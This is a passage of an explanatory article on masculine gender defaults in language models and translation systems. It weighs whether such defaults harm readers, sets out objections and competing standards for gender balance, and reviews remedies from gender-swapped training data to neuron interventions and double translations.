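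The share would rise further if people also began to write like the models. Some evidence suggests that AI tools make people's writing more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and social media posts. When language models polished or rewrote texts, the complexity of the writing varied 21% to 50% less. The models also strengthened patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppressed others.

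SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability in writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier use of language models continued to reduce the complexity of people's language afterwards. The rewriting experiments make it plausible that ChatGPT caused the drop, though the timing alone does not prove it.

The study by Sourati and colleagues supports only one step of the feedback claim, because they did not count masculine forms or train new models on the results. Zaranis and colleagues provide evidence for another step. They found that filtering translations with the metrics developers use removed more feminine versions than masculine ones.

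Other findings suggest that training new models on the output of older ones may not strengthen masculine defaults. In French, the models that Doyen and Todirascu tested used masculine generics about as often as people did, so adding the models' answers to the training text would barely change the share of masculine generics. In English stories about people at work, several models wrote about more women than men. A new model trained on those stories would write about more female doctors, though if it were trained on the animal stories, its bears would almost never be female.

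## Is a masculine default in a model a harm?

A masculine default harms some people directly. For example, a woman who has to correct a machine translation about herself spends time that a man would not have to. It is harder to show that the default harms people who merely read a model's output, because that argument requires several more steps, and researchers have tested some of them only on text written by people.

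### The argument in four premises

The argument about readers runs as follows:

1. Models write masculine forms or invent male characters when nothing in the context calls for them.
2. People who read these texts think of men more readily than of women or non-binary people.
3. This leaves women and non-binary people out, or costs them something.
4. A few models write for a very large number of people, which makes even a small effect serious.

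To support the first premise, researchers have to count how often models use the masculine when the context leaves gender open. The counts are convincing for translation, for French and for talking animals in English, but not for many English stories about people at work, in which several models write about more women than men. Anyone making the argument therefore has to make it separately for each language and task.

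The claim about what readers imagine needs to be tested on readers. Existing experiments support it when people have to name or choose someone, but they used sentences psychologists had written. A chatbot's answer about a medicine may mention *les patients* once in ten paragraphs, and the experiments don't show whom, if anyone, its readers imagine.

The step from a mental picture to a loss is the weakest. It needs either evidence that people end up worse off or an argument that being left out is bad in itself. *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?* (2025), a review of 34 studies, cites an experiment by Vervecken and Hannover (2015) with girls of primary school age. The girls were less interested in jobs such as astronaut and firefighter, and less confident that they could do them, when the description used the masculine form instead of a pair of masculine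 and feminine forms. The wording affected something that matters to the girls, but a child's answer on the day of an experiment is weak evidence of the career she will choose. Most masculine generics also have nothing to do with choosing a job.

The premise about scale needs an estimate of the effect on each reader, because any error in that estimate carries over to the total. Chien and Danks (2024) point out in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that a minute effect on one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not call for action, while the same effect across a whole group may. Suppose a million women each see a job advertisement, and masculine wording lowers the chance that a woman applies from 5% to 4.9%. Employers would receive 1,000 fewer applications from women, though hardly any of the women would notice a difference.

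An experiment would need about 740,000 women for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual level of significance. An effect can therefore be large in total across many readers and still be far too small for an ordinary experiment to find. But if the true effect is zero, the total across a million readers is also zero.

Scale also matters only if models change what people read. The French models that Doyen and Todirascu tested used masculine generics about as often as French speakers do, so someone reading a model's text instead of a person's would see about as many. In the animal stories, however, a reader would see far fewer female characters.

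### What makes a representation harmful?

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues introduced the distinction between allocative and representational harm in 2017. Crawford presented it that year in a keynote to machine-learning researchers. According to Gizmodo (2017), she contrasted the technical meaning of "bias", an error in estimation or sampling, with a system's effects on different groups of people.

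*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines a representational harm as one that arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A masculine generic does not fit this definition easily. The French masculine plural *étudiants* ("students") shows nobody in an unfavourable light, and under the traditional rule it includes women, but people disagree about whether it fails to recognise them.

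The animal stories are an easier case. They had hardly any female animals, and under-representation is one of the five kinds of representational harm that *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) attributes to Barocas and colleagues. But judging that a group appears too rarely requires some idea of how often it ought to appear.

Researchers often don't explain why a bias is harmful. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none at all. They found no apparent ethical concern in 32%, which often focused on system performance. Allocative harms were part of the motivation for 21% of the papers, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to be motivated by what might happen if someone used the vectors to filter CVs.

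Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. This is easy for translation. If a system translates a woman's biography with masculine forms, she has to spend longer correcting it than a man would to get the same service. When a chatbot uses the masculine plural in an answer, the behaviour is just as easy to name, but it is harder to say who is harmed and how.

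Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harms matter in their own right, even when nobody loses a job or a loan, because language helps keep some groups above others, for instance by passing on beliefs about them. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, turn this idea into a definition. Speech act theory separates the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. In "Can you pass the salt?", the purpose is to make a request, and one effect may be that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat a system's output as an utterance, and say it causes a representational harm if one of its effects is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy.

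The distinction between purpose and effect usefully separates what a model writes from what the text does to people. But Corvi and colleagues also hold that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, because it reproduces a picture of the world that contains the hierarchy. On that view, a text could be harmful before anyone had read it. This makes the harm easy to establish but hard to weigh against anything else, since establishing it doesn't show how much worse off anyone is.

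Their definition also applies to one output at a time. An output counts as "erasing" if it ignores socially important differences, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. A single story in which a bear is "he" doesn't deny anything about female bears, and the pattern appears only across thousands of stories. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, nevertheless reported the animal stories under a headline about models that "practically erase" female characters. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look at particular outputs and not at distributions, so their scheme would need extending to cover most masculine defaults.

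### Harms that do not show in behaviour

Chien and Danks think that most definitions of representational harm focus too much on visible conduct, such as discrimination or insults. They want definitions to include changes in what people believe, feel and consider possible. In one of their examples, a program labels a loan applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant loses no money, but may come to think less of themselves because of an incorrect label.

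One harm that Chien and Danks list is that a person considers fewer options, which is close to what Vervecken and Hannover found among schoolgirls. Another of their examples resembles a masculine default. A user asks ChatGPT for some famous soccer stars, and the list begins with Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. Chien and Danks see possible harms in such a conversation, depending on who the user is, even though the answer is informative and withholds nothing. It might affect a girl who plays soccer differently from an adult who wants help with a quiz.

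Their wider definition does not make harm easier to prove. They criticise earlier work for leaving it unclear whether skewed output causes inequality or reflects it. They want researchers to measure changes in people's minds, for example with validated psychological questionnaires. By that test, a count of masculine nouns is a reason to look for harm but not enough to prove it.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026) similarly counts an effect on someone's emotional life as a harm if it sets back their wellbeing or their control over their feelings, even if they do not recognise it as harmful. This matters for masculine defaults because a woman who has read masculine generics all her life may not notice them. But if researchers cannot rely on her account, they need other evidence that she is worse off.

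### Harms, wrongs and annoyances

In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain that most writing on harmful algorithms never defines harm. They draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to an interest, which is anything a person has a stake in. On his account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

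The result depends on what "otherwise" means. A woman who uses Google Translate for her biography probably spends less time than she would translating it by hand, but she spends more than she would with a program that worked as well for her as it does for a man. Researchers who describe a quality-of-service gap are making the second comparison, which seems right because both users came for the same service. The choice of comparison matters even more for a French reader. A chatbot's masculine plural leaves her no worse off than the same plural from a human writer, but perhaps slightly worse off than a word pair would.

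Feinberg also separated harms from wrongs. Wronging people means treating them unjustly. An employer who lays someone off for good reasons harms that person without wronging them, and some wrongs do no harm. If a developer could easily give women equally usable translations but doesn't, women might have a complaint about fairness even if each of them loses only a minute.

Feinberg put unpleasant experiences that set back no interest in a third category, hurts and offences. The irritation that some readers feel at *étudiants* and others at *étudiant·es* belongs here if it doesn't otherwise affect their lives. Either reaction may be a good reason to change the wording, but it would be odd to call one a harm and the other a matter of taste.

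### "The masculine is correct"

The Real Academia Española, which publishes the standard dictionary and grammar of Spanish, treats the masculine as the unmarked gender. In its view, *los ciudadanos* already covers all citizens, so adding *y las ciudadanas* is unnecessary. The Académie française went further in 2017, when it declared that "inclusive" writing had put the French language in mortal danger. Someone who accepts these views can say that a model that writes *étudiants* for a mixed group has given the user the correct French they asked for.

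Masculine generics can be grammatically correct in French, so they are not always mistakes. But there are usually other correct wordings. *Les élèves* and *les étudiantes et les étudiants* are ordinary French too, so grammar does not force a model to choose the masculine. The rule that a masculine noun can refer to a mixed group also doesn't determine whom readers will think of.

The objection also covers only some cases. It does not excuse a system that uses the masculine for a professor in Italian after the English has called her "she", and it does not apply when a model calls a bear "he" in English, where no rule requires it.

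Some governments have sided with the academies, but their rules still allow writers to name both genders in full. In a 2017 circular, the French prime minister told ministries not to use inclusive writing in official texts, but recommended *le candidat ou la candidate* for recruitment notices. The French education ministry barred forms with a midpoint from schools in 2021, and Bavaria banned forms with an asterisk, colon or underscore from schools and public offices in 2024. A model could follow all of these rules and still use far fewer masculine generics than models do now.

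### "Readers don't like the alternatives"

Many people dislike gender-fair language, and a model that annoys its readers serves them badly. The 2025 review describes several studies of why people dislike it. In a 1998 survey by Parks and Roberton, 40% of respondents said they rejected such language mainly because change is difficult, and 11% said the usual wording was not sexist. In a study by Vergoossen and colleagues (2020), participants appealed to traditional usage in about 40% of their statements. Only 6.3% of participants thought gender-inclusive language disrupted communication.

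In a 2002 German study, readers found gender-fair texts as simple, concise and pleasant as masculine ones. Most studies in the review found that gender-fair language did not hinder understanding, although one from 2024 found that it reduced comprehension in certain conditions.

According to *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?*, people with sexist beliefs consistently have a lower opinion of gender-inclusive language. This helps predict who will object, but it does not show that their objections are wrong. A reader without those beliefs may still find *vendeur(euse)* ugly or wonder how to say it aloud.

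The objection supports a model that adapts to its user, not a masculine default for everyone, because some users prefer to avoid masculine generics. In one German online survey from 2015, the average attitude to gender-inclusive language was neutral among both women and men. The wording also often affects people other than the person who chooses it. An employer may prefer the masculine in a job advertisement, but any harm is to the women who read it and decide not to apply.

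### "The model only reflects reality"

The accuracy objection usually comes up in arguments about stereotypes. *AI, gender bias and development*, a page by the United Nations Development Programme, summarises a 2024 study by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Language models in that study linked women with words such as "home" and "family", and men with words such as "executive" and "career". When models completed sentences that began with a person's gender, about 20% of the answers were sexist or misogynistic, according to Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI*.

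In June 2026, UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, cited the same associations in *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*. The statement calls for gender equality at every stage of an AI system's development, use and governance, and reports that only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy. It does not discuss masculine generics, so it is an official position on gender bias in AI but not on the masculine default.

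The Center for Family & Human Rights (C-Fam), which opposes UN Women's proposals, replied on 3 July that models trained on human writing are "arguably only reflecting reality" and that UN Women wants to present the world as it would like it to be.

Chien and Danks argue for a broader definition of harm but accept part of this reasoning. An unflattering association is not harmful in itself. A model that links low education with poor credit may describe the economy correctly, and the information could help a government widen access to finance. Removing the link might lead a bank to approve loans for people who lack the support to repay them.

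C-Fam's argument from accuracy has some force as a defence of stereotypes that match employment figures, but it cannot defend a system that uses masculine forms for almost everyone. Accuracy mostly counts against masculine defaults, because translation systems use masculine forms for workers far more often than labour statistics would suggest. A model reflects its training text, and writers do not mention men and women in proportion to their numbers.

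Critics can also point out that most doctors and lawyers in the English stories are women, which makes it seem odd to say that models have a masculine default. This is a reason to narrow the claim. A woman correcting her biography in Italian still has the same work to do, but the English stories about work don't support the argument about harm. For consistency, the surplus of women in those stories should also count as a possible harm to men. If girls lose something when every firefighter is male, boys may lose something when every nurse is female. Chien and Danks mention male nurses whose competence people question.

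### What should the model have written?

Every claim that a model writes too few women assumes some right number. Researchers have used at least four standards, often without defending their choice. They give different answers even for a sentence as simple as this one:

"The baker closed the shop early because ... was tired."

Suppose a model completes it 100 times and writes "she" 40 times and "he" 60 times. The table shows how many times the model should have written "she" by each standard. The figure for human behaviour is what Boyce and colleagues found for a baker, and the labour figure is invented.

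| Standard | "She" should appear | A model that writes "she" 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 times | has 10 too few |
| Labour statistics, if 60% of bakers are women | 60 times | has 20 too few |
| Human behaviour | about 30 times | has about 10 too many |
| The user's wish, if the user asked for a woman | 100 times | has 60 too few |

A researcher could therefore use the same sentences to report either that this model is biased against women or that it is fairer to them than people are.

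Equal shares are the simplest standard and suit cases where nobody has relevant information, such as a bear in a story. They are less convincing for a realistic account of a mine in 1900. Labour statistics suit descriptions of a whole workforce. This standard fits Blodgett and colleagues' classification of language that misrepresents the distribution of groups in the population as a representational harm. But labour statistics do not cover bears, they vary between countries, and a model that followed them would repeat any existing imbalance. They also describe bakers as a group, so they cannot show whether a particular baker is a woman.

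Comparing a model with people shows only whether it makes things worse than a human writer would. The French models pass this test and the animal stories fail it. That comparison is right for the premise about scale, but it is a poor test of whether the result is good, because a model could match people exactly and reproduce their whole bias.

When a request specifies a gender, the model should follow it. If someone asks for a story about a female baker, or for a translation of a text that says "she", gender statistics are irrelevant. A masculine translation of "she" is therefore the clearest error. But most requests leave gender open, so this rule doesn't cover them.

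The comparison researchers make should depend on the alleged harm. To assess the effort of correcting translations, they should compare women with men who use the same system. To assess the effect on readers, they should compare what people imagine after reading the model's text with what they imagine after reading a neutral version. The share of masculine words is not enough to establish whether either harm occurs.

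All the standards except the user's wish are also limited because they set a target for many stories, but a user usually reads only one. Someone who asks for a story about a baker gets a male or female baker, and would have to ask many times to see whether the model is balanced.

### Balanced between two

For Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), even a perfect balance of women and men would not be enough. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, they argue that research on gender bias usually tries to weaken the association between words such as "man" or "woman" and words such as "engineer", but keeps the assumption that there are exactly two genders and that the body determines which one a person has. They cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, more than 93% of which treated gender as binary.

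Several measures of the masculine default don't show whether a system produces wording that fits non-binary people. For example, a translation system can have an even Prior Bias of 50% and still never produce such wording.

To see what concept of gender models had learned, Hafner and colleagues gave 16 openly available models English sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is ...". They computed the probability of endings such as *a man*, *a woman* and *nonbinary*. If a model splits a word into several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over the tokens:

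log P(*nonbinary*) = log P(*non*) + log P(*bi* | *non*) + log P(*nary* | *nonbi*)

Each probability also depends on the beginning of the sentence. For comparison, the researchers used 47 nouns unrelated to people, such as *windscreen* and *courthouse*.

Every model gave its highest probability to either *a man* or *a woman*. In several models, *genderqueer*, *genderfluid* and *two-spirit* were less likely than a typical noun from the unrelated list. Hafner and colleagues also computed a score that rises as a model more strongly prefers the conventional pairings, such as testosterone with *a man*. Larger models tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.89), with scores ranging from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for one of the largest.

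These results are open to the accuracy objection. Most people with typically male levels of testosterone are men, so *a man* is a sensible prediction. Words such as *genderfluid* are also rare, and a rare word gets a low probability in almost any sentence. The stronger evidence is that these words were less probable than *courthouse*, which makes no sense in that position, although their rarity may partly explain this too.

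Hafner and colleagues warn that training a model to balance "man" and "woman" might distort or suppress its representations of other identities. They compared existing models and did not measure any of them before and after such training, so this prediction is untested. They also make a conceptual point that holds even if the prediction is wrong. A developer who aims for equal shares has to decide how many groups to include, and choosing only two leaves some people out.

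Including non-binary people can also conflict with making women visible. The animal stories would have scored highly on a measure of neutral wording, although they had almost no female characters.

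## What reduces masculine defaults, and what does each remedy give up?

Developers can reduce masculine defaults by changing the training text, training the model further, altering its internal workings, rewording the prompt or processing the output. In a Polish experiment, further training on gender-fair text worked far better than a detailed prompt, though the model still missed about a third of the changes it should have made. Most remedies have side effects, such as altered meaning, longer sentences or poorer translations.

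### Swapping genders in the training text

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training sentence with the genders swapped, so that a sentence about a man gets a twin about a woman. In English, a program mostly has to swap pronouns and a few nouns. Italian is harder because, as Manna and colleagues point out, several parts of speech have to agree. Compare:

- English: "The new director is tired and her room is cold."
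- English, swapped: "The new director is tired and his room is cold."
- Italian: *La nuova direttrice è stanca e la sua stanza è fredda.*
- Italian, swapped: *Il nuovo direttore è stanco e la sua stanza è fredda.*

The swap changes one word in English and four in Italian. The program must also leave *sua*, *fredda* and the second *la* unchanged, because they agree with the feminine noun *stanza* ("room"), regardless of whose room it is.

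Masculine generics cause a further problem. In the earlier example of 100 mentions of French students, *étudiants* appeared 70 times and *étudiantes* 30 times. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence gives 100 of each. But 40 of the original masculine forms referred to students in general or to mixed groups, and the copies present them as women only. Developers can avoid this error by swapping only the sentences about specific men or women, but the masculine then still accounts for 100 of the 160 mentions, or 63%.

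### Training on gender-fair text

Developers can instead train a model on texts in which people have replaced the masculine generics. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) does this with examples made for the purpose. Instruction tuning on ordinary translation tasks only modestly reduced the masculine Prior Bias of the Tower models.

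Polish has masculine generics like those of French and also marks gender on past-tense verbs. *Szli* ("they walked") becomes *szli i szły* when a writer names both genders. Two annotators rewrote laws, news, stories and other texts in gender-fair Polish, and a third person reviewed the results. This produced 23,532 training examples. A model trained on them must also learn which masculine words to leave unchanged, such as *wujek* ("uncle"), which refers to a man, and *komitet* ("committee"), which doesn't refer to a person.

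To score a model's rewriting, Wróblewska and Żuk compared the words it introduced with those in the human version. Precision is the share of the model's new words that match, and recall is the share of the required new words that the model produced. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results for Bielik-11B, a Polish model that did best after training.

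| Version of the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short request | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Untrained, detailed guidelines in the prompt | 1.7% | 15.3% | 3.1 |
| Trained on gender-fair text | 72.7% | 65.1% | 68.7 |

The F1 of 3.1 understates how much the guidelines helped. With them, the model produced 15% of the required words, but it also rewrote much of the text it should have left alone, so its precision was close to zero. The trained model changed little beyond the required words.

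Training slightly lowered the model's accuracy on a general Polish knowledge test, from 56.6% to 55.7%. A version trained for translation scored 55.9%. On the test written by human translators, the BLEU score for English into Polish fell from 41.5 to 34.3 after training on the larger of two datasets. This is evidence against Wróblewska and Żuk's conclusion that models can learn inclusive wording without translating worse. BLEU can penalise correct wording, but the reference translations were gender-fair, which should have favoured the trained model. Translation from Polish into English improved, from 47.6 to 57.3.

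The training examples also contained no non-binary forms, because Polish has no standard ones yet.

Training a small model for the task can make up for its size. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that smaller models had more trouble rewriting Italian neutrally, whether or not they specialised in Italian. Yet the small models that Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) trained for *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* matched or beat the best open model in their comparison. Their paper describes a trade-off in choosing training data between making the output more neutral and keeping the original meaning.

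### Switching off neurons

A language model contains many units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every token. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to one kind of gendered wording. The study recorded neuron activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on thousands of English sentences labelled masculine, feminine or neutral.

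They then scored each neuron on three measures. One is the standardised difference between its average activation on, say, feminine sentences (μ₁) and on all the others (μ₂), where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances:

*d* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

If a neuron averages 0.6 on feminine sentences and 0.2 on the rest, and both variances are 0.16, then *d* is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. The other measures compare how often the neuron is active and how large the difference in averages is relative to μ₂. A neuron counts as feminine if its combined score is highest for feminine sentences and passes a threshold. Most of the neurons selected from the larger dataset were in the first three layers.

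Next, You and colleagues switched off the neurons for two of the three gender categories and asked the models to rewrite sentences in the third. Two people judged 200 rewrites made with this intervention and 200 made without it. The share with the right gender rose from 85% to 99% according to one judge, and from 87% to 94% according to the other. The judges disagreed about how the intervention affected meaning. One found that the share of rewrites that kept the original meaning rose from 98% to 100%, while the other found that it fell from 93% to 86%.

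Automatic word counts show a much smaller effect. In Qwen2.5 with the larger dataset, the intervention raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra feminine word in every 590. Neutral wording was the hardest to control, and its share rose in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset.

The prompts always specified a gender, so the experiment shows only that the intervention helps a model follow a request for a specific gender. Testing whether it also reduces the masculine default would require prompts that leave gender open.

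### Asking for gender-fair language

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to include other genders, and large models often do. For *GENDEROUS* (2025), Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems had several systems translate sentences such as "The assistant finished the work". Without special instructions, an average of 77% of GPT-4o's translations into Greek, German and Spanish were masculine. When the researchers asked it for all possible gender alternatives for 30 of the sentences, it gave between two and four translations of each on average. In Greek, 50% of these were feminine and 47% masculine, while in German each made up 29%.

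Neutral or inclusive alternatives remained less common, at 2% in Greek, 8% in Spanish and 17% in German. EuroLLM, a smaller model, generated praise for the user's attention to gender but hardly any usable translations.

Even when the English sentence contained a neutral pronoun, as in "The assistant finished their work", GPT-4o still used the masculine in 83% to 87% of its translations into the same three languages and never used a neutral form.

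Requests that don't mention gender can also affect gendered wording. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied English words such as *congressperson* and the singular *they*. When models were asked for "correct" or "natural" language, the results most resembled what they wrote when asked to reflect conservative values. Someone who only wants a text polished may therefore lose some of its gender-neutral words.

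In *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four models 527 sentences from personal websites to revise, each in three versions, for example with *firefighter*, *firewoman* or *fireman*. The prompts said the text was about a friend and indicated the friend's gender or pronouns. The models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with neutral wording. They did so more often when the prompt stated the friend's gender or pronouns outright than when it only used a pronoun in passing.

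When the models explained why they had replaced a gendered noun with a neutral one, they mentioned inclusivity in 58% of cases for a non-binary friend, 48% for a woman and 38% for a man. They thus presented inclusive wording as somewhat more relevant to non-binary people and women. Watson and colleagues connect this to a problem that feminist and trans-inclusive reformers have described, in which people treat inclusive wording as a concern of women or trans people rather than the ordinary way to refer to anyone. If models do the same, *fireman* can remain the normal word when nobody has mentioned gender.

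### Showing both translations

A translation tool can also leave the choice to the user. In December 2018 Google Translate began to show both feminine and masculine translations for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. It had previously translated the Turkish *o bir doktor* only as "he is a doctor", and now it also showed "she is a doctor". Google left support for non-binary gender for later.

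Google Translate still offers these double translations, though Google warns that they do not work with all of its options. According to an earlier version of the help page, *Get gendered translations*, they are available for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages.

Longer texts are difficult because the number of possible versions doubles with each person whose gender is unspecified. A sentence about a doctor, a patient and a lawyer has eight. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* describes a translation model that avoids this by writing both forms wherever they differ and linking each pair to the person it describes. For "The doctor is happy", a Spanish translation could contain *el médico / la médica* and *contento / contenta*, both linked to "doctor", so the user only has to choose the gender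 once.

Other tools rewrite a finished text. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) used hand-written rules to rewrite English sentences with the singular *they*, then trained a model on the results. The model did better than the rules. Even in English, this rewriting takes some grammatical analysis, since *her* becomes *them* in "I saw her" but *their* in "her car". *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a system in which GPT-3.5 writes a neutral version and simple rules then derive an all-female and an all-male version from it.

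In French, changing pronouns isn't enough to remove masculine defaults. *GeNRe* (2025) replaces masculine generics with collective nouns. For example, *les soldats* ("the soldiers") could become *l'armée* ("the army"). This doesn't work when a sentence refers to particular individuals, such as three soldiers on a train.

### What counts as a neutral translation?

Researchers test gender-neutral translation with GeNTE, which contains 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament and their Italian translations. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE, with 1,500 sentences for each language. Half of the English sentences state someone's gender, for example by referring to a Commissioner as "he", and the translation should keep that gender. The other half leave gender open and should be translated neutrally.

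A translation counts as neutral only if none of its references to people indicate their gender. The Italian *persona* ("person") is therefore acceptable, although the noun is grammatically feminine. Savoldi and colleagues told the models to avoid word pairs and newly invented endings. The table compares the original translations of the opening of one sentence in the collection, "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", with neutral ones by professional translators.

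| Language | Gendered | Neutral | Literal meaning of the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | *I pensionati sono favorevoli* | *Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli* | Retired people are in favour |
| Spanish | *Los pensionistas están a favor* | *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* | There are pensioners who are in favour |
| German | *Die Rentner begrüßen* | *Die Menschen in Rente begrüßen* | The people in retirement welcome |
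| Greek | *Οι συνταξιούχοι είναι υπέρ* | *Τα συνταξιοδοτημένα άτομα είναι υπέρ* | The retired individuals are in favour |

The Italian version keeps the meaning and adds a word. In Spanish, *pensionistas* has the same form for women and men, so the translator only had to remove the masculine article *los*. But without *los*, the sentence means only that some pensioners are in favour, not pensioners in general.

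Translators also neutralise sentences in different ways. When three of them worked on the same sentence, they all wrote the same thing in only 9% to 15% of cases. Because there was no single correct answer to check a model's wording against, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each translation was neutral. Its judgements matched human ones 92% of the time.

Savoldi and colleagues tested five open models from 2024, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model labelled sentences as gendered or neutral and then translated them. The models labelled well, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94, and handled stated genders reliably. They were much less reliable at writing neutral translations, especially in Italian and Greek. Often a model labelled a sentence "neutral" and then translated it with a masculine form.

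To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five models. The label the model had just written contributed about equally to gendered and neutral translations, so it had little effect on the wording. The guidelines and the examples of neutral translations contributed most. This fits their finding that adding guidelines improved the neutral translations, particularly in larger models.

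Newer models may do better, but the test also uses text that favours neutral wording. *GFG* (2024), a set of Italian tasks that includes GeNTE, describes formal institutional writing as the setting where people most accept neutral language. For example, *tutta la cittadinanza* ("the whole citizenry"), a GeNTE example given in *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), suits a parliamentary speech better than a text message.

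### "Ask your doctor"

Each remedy aims to avoid gender, name both genders, or use each gender equally often. Suppose a chatbot ends its answer about a medicine with the German for "Ask your doctor".

| Aim | German wording | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None (masculine default) | *Fragen Sie Ihren Arzt* | Women doctors are easy to overlook |
| Neutral wording | *Holen Sie ärztlichen Rat ein* ("Seek medical advice") | Women remain unnamed, and "your doctor" disappears |
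| Both forms | *Fragen Sie Ihre Ärztin oder Ihren Arzt* | Seven words instead of four, and only two genders |
| Balanced assignment | *Ihre Ärztin* in half of the answers, *Ihren Arzt* in the other half | Each reader sees only one gender |

Neutral wording includes everyone in principle, but German speakers named fewer women after it than after a word pair, and the mostly neutral animal stories had hardly any female characters. Savoldi and colleagues similarly say that neutral wording includes non-binary people without making them visible, while new pronouns or endings would make them visible. Watson and colleagues also warn of "degendering", using neutral terms to avoid acknowledging a trans person's gender. For example, a trans woman who calls herself a "businesswoman" may not want a model to change that to "businessperson".

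The word pair makes women more visible to readers, but it becomes tiresome when a text mentions doctors in every sentence. In Italian or Polish, the adjectives or verbs may need doubling too. How natural each option sounds depends on the language. Swedish dictionaries now include the neutral pronoun *hen*, but Polish has no settled equivalent. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) therefore warns against imposing one language's constructions on another.

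Balanced assignment works best for invented characters, since a bear in a story can be female without contradicting anything. It is riskier in general advice, because *Ärztin* (German for a female doctor) excludes men, and riskier still for real people. Suppose a system translates sentences about 40 female and 60 male real doctors, and the source never indicates their gender. Always using the masculine misgenders the 40 women, while choosing at random misgenders about 20 women and 30 men. Random choice therefore spreads the errors more evenly but makes about 10 more of them. Showing both versions avoids these errors if the user knows the doctor's gender and takes the time to choose.
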